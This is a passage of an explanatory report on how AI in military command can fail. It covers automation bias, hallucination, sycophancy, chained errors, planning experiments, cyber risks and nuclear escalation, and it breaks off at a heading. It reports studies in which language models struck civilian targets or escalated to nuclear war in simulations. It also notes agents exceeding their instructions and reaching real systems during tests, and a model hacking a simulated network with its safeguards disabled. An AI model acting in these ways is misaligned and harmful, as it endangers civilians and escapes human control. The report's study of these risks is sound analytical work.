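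To replace these figures with real ones, an investigator would need to know how many qualified people worked on each shift, what other duties they had, how many candidate targets they rejected, and which targets they had reviewed before the war. The average review time per target could still be misleading, because a mobile missile launcher may get two minutes and a command bunker two weeks, and the first day was much busier than most. The best evidence would be a log showing when each reviewer opened a target's file, what they looked at and when they approved it.

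*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post from 11 March by Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command. He wrote that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true. If software only saves the time that staff used to spend copying data between systems, they can spend longer on judgement. But commanders can also use the saved time to strike more targets, and published figures do not show how Central Command divided the time between these uses.

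### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have plenty of time. The two F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had about eight minutes, and the staff who reviewed the Minab building had years. Lack of time is clearly the problem in some cases, such as that of the Patriot crew that had about a minute to identify a British Tornado. More often, extra time may not have helped the reviewer find the error.

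If everything on an officer's screen comes from one source, another hour of review may only make her more certain. The cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture of the aircraft, which is a large part of why the researchers could count their wrong answers as errors. In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one feature completely, so participants could not verify the advice, and those rounds were left out when the researchers measured bias. An officer approving a target often cannot verify the advice either. She needs evidence that the software did not select or interpret, such as a new photograph, a report from someone nearby or a telephone call to an analyst who knows the area.

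Explanations from the software can help operators catch mistakes if they point to the original evidence, for instance by showing the date of an image. But Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

The reviewer must also be free to reject the system's recommendations. Bainbridge's plant operators could at least switch the process to manual, and at one plant they did so on night shifts unless managers were present. A junior officer whose commander wants 300 targets by morning may be replaced if she rejects too many. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an organisation's standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, training individuals will not correct the organisation's mistake.

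Software can also make refusal harder. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is particularly strong where the interface encourages people to accept by default without giving a reason. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification, tired people will approve more often. Requiring a reason for either choice would remove that imbalance, but operators who review several hundred targets a day might soon give reasons as automatically as they approve targets.

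Lushenko quotes a longer list of conditions from the scholar Schwarz. Besides having adequate information and a chance to intervene in time, the user should be trained, and the system should be predictable, transparent, reliable and properly tested. Most of these are beyond an operator's control. She cannot test the software during her shift or find out what its developers left out of the training data. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* similarly argues from the laws of war that armed forces must take precautions to verify targets at every stage, and that people other than the operator must take some of those precautions.

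## What new ways of failing do AI models and shared networks add?

A conventional program that has no coordinates for a target usually returns an error message or an empty field, so an officer can see that something is missing. A machine-learning model often returns an answer anyway. Engineers make such a model by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples, rather than by writing rules, and its wrong answers often look just like right ones. In a 2023 policy brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Hoffman and Kim describe the resulting dilemma for commanders, who want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield but then have to wonder whether the AI itself has failed.

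### Conditions unlike the training data

Imagine a vision model that sorts vehicles into tanks, lorries and missile launchers, and whose developers trained it mostly on pictures from a dry summer. For each new picture, the model gives every type a raw score, z, and converts the scores into percentages that must add up to 100. A common formula for the first type is:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃)

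An AI model can misidentify an object with high confidence when its training pictures included nothing like it. Suppose a drone photographs a school bus half covered in snow, and the model was trained without pictures of buses. If its raw scores are 1 for a tank, 2 for a lorry and 5 for a launcher, the standard softmax formula converts them into 94 percent confidence that the bus is a launcher. The formula has no built-in option for "none of these". Developers can add a category for other objects, but the model has to learn that from examples too, and nobody can collect examples of everything that might appear in a war. They can also adjust the percentages to match the model's record on test pictures, but this works only as long as new pictures resemble the test pictures.

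Unfamiliar conditions also cause many errors at once, a problem known as common-cause failure. Two tired analysts seldom make the same mistake, but if every headquarters along a front uses the same model, a snowfall can make it mislabel similar vehicles everywhere on the same morning. An officer who asks a neighbouring headquarters for a second opinion will then get the same wrong label.

Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, call the wider danger a "fragility trap". They argue that a command system tuned for speed may fail to recognise an unexpected event and still keep recommending decisions quickly. They propose deliberately stressing the system in small ways so that its designers can learn from the failures. Their argument is theoretical, with no experiment to support it. Hoffman and Kim add that existing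 ways of making AI more robust often solve one problem and make another worse.

### Confident false statements

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. If a planner asks how much weight a bridge can carry and no document gives the figure, the model may still answer "60 tonnes", because reports about bridges often contain numbers like that. The answer will look as authoritative as one copied from an engineer's survey. AI developers call such false statements hallucinations.

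How often this happens depends partly on how readily a model guesses instead of declining to answer. For example, one model might guess on 60 percent of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and another on 5 percent.

Those rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not of all its answers. In a made-up example, the first model knows the answers to 80 of a planner's 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the other 20. It gives 92 answers, of which 12, or roughly one in eight, are false. If the second model also knows 80, it gives 81 answers, of which one is false. However, a model that seldom guesses may also know less.

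A headquarters can reduce a model's guessing by giving it reliable documents. This helps much less if the documents are out of date, as the target record for the Minab school was. In Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a US Air Force colonel also warns that language models may not have learned the forces' jargon and acronyms.

### Reworded questions and missing details

Language models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which is known as sycophancy. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. If one intelligence officer asks a model, "Is this convoy preparing to attack?" and another asks, "Is this convoy withdrawing?", both may get a yes, supported by different details from the same reports. If they brief the commander separately, she will hear two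 confident assessments and may not learn that the difference came from the wording of the questions.

Summaries can mislead even when every sentence in them is true. For example, a scout might report that six vehicles left a depot at four in the morning, that two seemed to be towing launchers, that fog made it hard to tell, and that a school bus was parked by the gate. A model might shorten this to "Six vehicles, two with launchers, left the depot at 04:00." This leaves out the scout's doubt and the school bus. A check for invented facts might flag the launchers, because the scout was unsure about them, but it would not flag the missing bus.

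People also leave things out, such as the distance missing from one of the 1967 messages about USS Liberty. A commander can ask a staff officer what he left out and why, and the officer may remember. A language model can reread the original if it still has access to it, but its explanation of why it omitted something may be another guess. The risk grows with the volume of reports, because commanders then need summaries more and have less time to read the originals.

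### How a guess becomes an established fact

Errors like these matter more when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose a vision model estimates a 70 percent chance that an object is a launcher. If it is, a second program estimates an 80 percent chance that a nearby radio belongs to its crew. If both are right, a third model estimates a 60 percent chance that the crew is preparing to fire. The chance that all three conclusions are true is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34 percent. But each program passes on only its most likely answer, without the percentage. A language model then writes "Launcher crew preparing to fire", a planning tool recommends a strike, and the commander reads a claim that is probably false as fact.

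Staff can also mistake a repeated report for independent confirmation. Suppose officers think there is a 10 percent chance that a launcher is hidden in a village. They then receive a report that would be nine times as likely if the launcher were there than if it weren't, which raises the chance to 50 percent. A model includes the report in a daily summary, and another program later retrieves the summary. If the staff treat it as a second, independent report, they will raise the chance to 90 percent, although they have learned nothing new. People have always been able to make this mistake, but software makes it easier by rewording the report each time, so that the copies no longer look alike.

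Agents add a further risk. In 2026, some agents exceeded their instructions in civilian settings, and models from four companies reached real-world systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

### Plans in eight seconds

The best public evidence on AI in military planning comes from three experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Teams of developers built tools to help with battle planning, and the Air Force compared the tools' speed and accuracy with those of military staff. After the first experiment, it reported that AI had made planning seven times faster without more mistakes.

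In the second, held in July and August, staff and AI tools had to match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Staff working by hand wrote three alternative plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, 400 times the rate. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the AI's plans were workable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. He blamed them on developers having had only two weeks, and expected later tools to do better.

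The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more favourable and describes the software as about as accurate as people. It also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time, although one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Both accounts can be right, because the people made many mistakes too.

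Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one company's output. An officer could review just a few options per problem, but if software selects them, she depends on its ranking as well as its plans. If 70 percent of the options are valid, ten chosen at random will include three bad ones on average, and it takes an expert to notice a flaw such as a sensor that won't work in fog.

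The software did much better in the third experiment, in September. Seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 percent were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best one scored 97 percent, Henley reports.

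Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, which people forgot under pressure but the best software retained. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing so its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to do that work as the information arrived. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for human staff in general.

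The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of error Claude described. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in September, but a plan can use the wrong sensor without inventing any facts. TWZ covered the summer's experiment under the headline *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

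None of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97 percent of the time, about two-thirds of the plans would be free of errors before anyone checked them. Still, the experiment is evidence for automation. The people in it were tired, inexperienced and overloaded with reading, as the staff of many wartime headquarters will be, and more than half of their plans were unsound.

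### Which targets do language models choose?

A workable plan can still be unlawful, and the Air Force's published scores do not address lawfulness. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested the lawfulness of AI decisions in simulated air wars. In each simulation, one language model played six fictional governments for 14 turns. Each government could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes on military, civilian and "dual-use" targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, serve both soldiers and civilians, and striking them can be legal. The civilian targets were a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

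Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, splitting the runs evenly among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

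A run allowed up to 252 actions, so strikes on civilian targets made up at most one or two percent of the actions available. But even one attack on a hospital is serious. The models differed in how many civilian strikes they chose, although only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. Civilian strikes did not vary significantly by region.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The figure was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the strikes chosen rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall acknowledges that these values are rough, and they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

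The benchmark is limited evidence about today's systems. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and none had been adapted for military use. They played governments, with no lawyer or commander to reject a strike, and the benchmark had no human players for comparison. The results do show why a single successful test means little. A model that chooses a civilian target in one run out of six will usually pass a single test, but it has only a 16 percent chance of getting through ten runs without choosing one.

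The simulation also passed on information in a way that can lead to guesses being treated as facts. After each turn, a language model summarised what the governments had done, and the governments relied on that summary for their next decisions. Drinkall's four measures cover the targets chosen but not the accuracy of the summaries, so a distorted summary could have influenced a strike without the results revealing the distortion. Earlier work with a similar design examined whether language models escalate simulated crises.

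### The network as a target

An enemy can cause failures on purpose, and a network that many units share is an attractive target. False data can enter through a decoy that a camera photographs correctly, a fake position report or an altered record. It can also enter during a model's training. In October 2025, the AI Security Institute reported joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that this "data poisoning" may be easier than people had believed.

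An intruder inside the network can read plans, change them, or wait and shut something down at a critical moment. Even after discovering the intruder, the staff have to work out which entries they can still trust. Jamming blocks radio links, so the map may still show a unit at a place it left an hour ago. An outdated position is easier to notice than false data if the display shows the age of each report.

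Concern about shared networks predates current AI systems. Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's testing office warned in 2015 that weaknesses in an Army communications network put the entire defence network at risk because so many systems were connected to it.

Ten years later the Army received a similar warning about its new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Anduril, Palantir and several partners were building a prototype. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior technology official at the Army, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. Some applications had not been through the Army's security checks. One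 had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that needed assessment.

The companies and Chiulli's superior disputed the impression this gave, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that the memo was part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. The Army had resolved the problems by early October, according to Collins (2025). Prototypes normally have flaws, and reviews are meant to find them early. But the claim that these flaws were fixed comes from the Army and its contractors, and the details are not public.

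By the summer of 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans every application's code before and during use. In one test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. This is a clear improvement on a system with no logs, but mistakenly isolating a healthy application in battle would deprive soldiers of a tool they need.

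Security measures can also make software harder for soldiers to use. An earlier version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords in moving vehicles while wearing combat gloves, until commanders pushed for a single login.

The network also failed without enemy interference. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that at a large exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, equipment overheated, connections dropped and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some kept backup maps on whiteboards while they learned to use their tablets, since network faults don't affect a whiteboard, though it soon goes out of date. GAO found that after an exercise earlier in the year, Army testers had called the links resilient but said they had not pushed them to full capacity. The testers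 postponed a closer look at vulnerabilities, and at how the data layer performs on a degraded network, until later events.

### What AI adds to the attacker's side

Attackers can use AI too. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a test called Zero Energy. The institute simulated a company network, reviewed the security of its design and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. According to the institute's blog post, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

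The fastest attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 says the task was easier because the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

A classified military network would be harder to attack, because it usually has no direct connection to the internet and should have people watching it. In September 2025, however, the Army could not see what users were doing on the NGC2 prototype, so an intruder there would have had one of the advantages that the model had in the test. An attacker who spends $50 on an attempt can also afford to fail many times.

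In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes that year. Two months later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that after the Zero Energy test, the agency told organisations to reassess their resilience. This makes it more urgent for armed forces to fix known flaws, including the hundreds that Chiulli listed.

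### Separate or joined systems?

Keeping systems apart is an obvious defence that also causes failures, as the analyst's unconnected note about the Minab school showed. GAO's audit of joint command found that excessive secrecy significantly hinders data sharing, and officials did not know of anyone working on a solution. Leaders of the CJADC2 effort said the problem was beyond their authority. According to the audit, planners at US Central Command used to collect operational and logistical information separately and combine it in documents and slides. After the Pentagon connected two large data systems, they could see at once whether a plan would run into supply problems.

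Connecting systems can also increase the number compromised by intruders. Suppose ten systems each have a 2 percent chance of a successful intrusion in a year. If they are separate, an intruder who gets into one can't reach the others, and the expected number of compromised systems is 0.2 a year. If all ten are connected with no barriers between them, the chance that someone gets into at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and the intruder then reaches all ten. The expected number rises to about 1.8, nine times as many. Each system would have to be about ten times harder to break into to bring the number back to 0.2.

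This sum leaves out a benefit of joining systems. If a warning sits in one of ten separate systems and an officer has time to check three, she has a 30 percent chance of finding it. In a joined system, a single search could find it. Joined systems may also be easier to defend, because one skilled team can repair them all, whereas old, isolated systems can go years without attention. The figures are invented, and the net effect depends on whether a force loses more through missed information or through errors and intrusions that spread.

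Relying on one supplier lets failures spread further, because a flaw or bad update in its product can affect every headquarters that uses it. Officials from several organisations also told GAO that they feared becoming dependent on a single contractor's AI software for essential command functions and being unable to switch suppliers without great cost.

In *Army leaders*, a 2026 U.S. Army statement announcing that NGC2 was "ready to scale", the Army secretary argued that the biggest risk to national security was moving too slowly. That may be true when an enemy is modernising quickly, but it is a weaker argument for connecting every part of the network before testers have seen how it behaves under jamming or when an intruder is inside it.

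Armed forces can connect their systems and still restrict access to the data. GAO describes "zero trust", in which the network verifies every person and device requesting access and lets them see only the data they have permission to use. The Pentagon's plan for sharing information with allies also calls for protecting the data itself as well as the systems that hold it, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025). Both methods can limit how far an intruder gets, but they do much less against honest errors, because they check who may read or change an entry, not whether the entry is true. For example, the officers who used the outdated record for the Minab school were authorised to do so.

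## Could automated command systems start or widen a war before people can stop it?

Most of the failures described so far happened inside one country's command system. A crisis involves at least two such systems, each monitoring the other. If an error on one side sends real ships or aircraft forward, the other side's sensors will correctly detect the movement, and its officers will find no faulty chip or outdated record in their own system.

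Automated command systems may react to each other so quickly that leaders learn of the exchange only after somebody has fired. The defence analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war". The feared sequence starts when each country automates part of its command because its rival is doing so, and because a force that reacts late may lose its missiles before it can use them. "They have to go faster to keep up," Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours. One side's software might then detect drones near the border and recommend switching on more air-defence radars. The other side's software might classify the new radar signals as a sign of attack and recommend moving missile launchers out of their bases, which the first side's satellites would soon detect. Nobody would have tested the two systems together, since neither government would lend its system to the other.

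Testing an automated command system on its own is not enough, because whether a conflict escalates also depends on how the opposing system responds. Suppose, for illustration, that system A answers every move with one 0.9 times as forceful, which tends to calm things down, while system B answers with one 1.3 times as forceful. Each full round multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after ten rounds the moves are about 4.8 times as forceful as at the start. A's engineers could test their own system for years without discovering this. If they lowered A's response to 0.7, each round would multiply the force by 0.91 and the exchange would die down. But B's country could then push further without facing an equally forceful response, which A's generals might not accept.

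Real crises don't follow fixed ratios, and people can stop escalating at any point if they know what is happening. Automation gives them less time to do so. Ten rounds of replies take ten days if each side's staff meets once a day to consider its reply, but ten minutes if software completes a round every minute.

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that automating only small tactical decisions will do little to contain the risk, because tactical decisions have strategic effects and the line between a machine's analysis and a person's judgement tends to blur. In a shorter version for CSIS, he adds that false positives could set off spirals of escalation. His argument is theoretical, and nobody has documented a war that began this way. The best-known real example of fast automated systems reacting to one another comes from finance.

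### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). The official report by two US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, says that an investment fund started a program at 2:32 p.m. in New York to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the program was set to target sales of 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

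That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded many of them back and forth among themselves, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had appeared. For example, if volume rose from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute because the same contracts changed hands twice, the program's target would rise from 4,500 to 9,000. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

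At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then began to recover. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators describe the same sequence. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising, so the pause helped even though nobody had corrected the program.

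The pause covered only one contract, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues doubt that high-frequency traders caused the crash. They found that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell, and that all the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, later studies found that trading algorithms contributed to the crash, but not that they caused it. The crash is therefore weak evidence that machines will start a spiral by themselves, but better evidence that one careless instruction can do great damage when other systems react faster than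 people can.

The analogy with war fails most clearly because nobody can pause both sides. All E-mini traders used one exchange, which could stop everyone at once, but opponents in war have no shared system that could do this (Scharre, Foreign Policy, 2018). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting the market's circuit breakers to military AI, and a country could program its own weapons to stop after a given number of launches in a minute. But that would stop only one side, and a commander who believed an attack was under way would want to switch the limit off. Damage is also harder to reverse in war, because an exchange can cancel a plainly mistaken trade but nobody can undo a missile strike. Markets can also recover when low prices attract buyers, and wars have no similar mechanism.

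Most military exchanges leave people more time to intervene than trading in financial markets does, because ships, aircraft and troops take minutes or days to move, while a trade takes a fraction of a second. The comparison with markets fits best where machines already act within seconds, as in air defence, jamming and attacks on computer networks.

### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

Even without automation, leaders may have very little time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land, so that the missiles aren't destroyed in their silos. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that this can leave leaders "mere minutes", although in other situations they may have days or weeks.

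A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In November 1979, American officers needed almost six minutes to conclude that the missiles on their screens were false. If we assume that sending and carrying out a launch order takes another five minutes, a president has about 19 minutes to decide. If we assume that a missile fired from a nearby submarine arrives in 12 minutes, the same steps leave about one minute. With so little time, a government might want software to speed up the assessment, but an error in that software would be very hard to catch.

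AI could also make leaders more anxious to fire early. Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, worries about systems that reliably find mobile launchers and submerged submarines, because a country that expects to lose those weapons has a stronger reason to use them first. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such searches. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to shoot in a crisis.

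### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union partly automated its process for launching nuclear weapons. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-level officer operating it, who then decided whether to launch (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*).

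Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leaders. This could have made a war by mistake less likely, because leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a heavy conventional attack on command posts could meet both of the system's conditions by cutting the links to the leadership and causing explosions that sensors mistake for nuclear ones. The officer in the bunker would then have to judge the warning without being able to consult anyone senior.

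Automated threats may also be useful for blackmail. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the general public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. The reasoning is that a machine would carry out a suicidal threat that a leader might not. Survey answers may differ from what a government would do, but the result suggests that an aggressive state could gain something by removing its own control. Rendall and colleagues add that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Some American writers have called for a US version of Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington.

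*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier paper by Schwartz and Horowitz, describes how the next officer in Stanislav Petrov's position might simply trust such a system, and how an intruder might tamper with it to start a war or prevent retaliation. Disconnecting the system from the internet would not rule out tampering, because the Stuxnet computer attack reached an Iranian nuclear plant that was not connected either.

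### Systems that serve two kinds of war

A conventional war could also widen because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Some American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones and help missile defences intercept them, and some communications satellites carry orders for both kinds of force. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has a non-nuclear reason to attack these satellites. The attack would also deprive the United States of part of its nuclear warning or communications, and the United States might take it as preparation for a nuclear strike. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, set out this danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018).

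Acton's argument does not depend on AI, but targeting software could make the mistake easier to make. A program that ranks radars by how much their loss would weaken an enemy's air defence might put an early-warning radar near the top. Unless somebody has recorded that the radar also serves nuclear forces, the ranking will not reflect the risk of attacking it. The officers who planned the Minab strike had a similar gap in their records. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) reports that experts worry most that nuclear and conventional decisions are becoming harder to keep separate.

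Shanahan worries more about shared information than shared hardware. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 nuclear command (NC3) systems, and many ordinary intelligence and planning systems feed into them. If a vision model mislabels a launcher or a language model overstates a threat, the error can reach a nuclear decision through several reports, and the president may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

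In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or its formal decision procedures. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, telling senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on intelligence, planning and office work, although some work continues on AI to protect NC3 from hackers. If Shanahan is right that AI can influence nuclear decisions indirectly, its slow adoption within NC3 only partly limits the risk, because intelligence and planning tools are spreading fastest.

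In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN investigation described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). That title overstates what happened, since preparing to stop a ship is a long way from war and China might have responded with a protest. But the incident still shows how automation could start a war. A report written with a language model, far from any nuclear command system, led US forces to prepare to act against a nuclear power, without a second machine having to react to it.

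### Language models as national leaders

Researchers use war games because no country can safely rehearse a real crisis. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported an early example in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players directed forces that included many autonomous systems, and the machines' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended. The game depended on how people imagined future machines would behave, so it illustrates how such escalation could happen but doesn't show how likely it is.

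*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models behaved when they acted for invented nations in wargames. All five escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study prompted much of the later research, but its models are long out of date.

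Rivera's games had no human players for comparison, but Max Lamparth and colleagues included some in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put it more mildly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, writing that the models "can be more aggressive".

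Payne's own study was a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these actions, without numbers to show which were more severe.

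Each model played 12 games against its rivals and one against itself, which counts as two appearances, for a total of 14. The table shows the share of those appearances in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
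| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only one of the three cases of all-out war was deliberate, and Gemini chose it by the fourth turn. The other two, both involving GPT-5.2, came from a feature Payne added to imitate accidents. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was one. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned them into a full strategic attack. GPT-5.2's own choice contributed to the disaster, because it was already so extreme that a single error was enough.

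GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, the result matters for launch on warning, where a missile's flight time sets the deadline.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of actions. Models responded to threats by escalating further more often than by complying, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz's human respondents became more willing to back down.

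The rules of the game may explain much of this. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. They ran each version only a few times. Unlike in Payne's game, players could set their own goals and write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

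### The same question, asked five times

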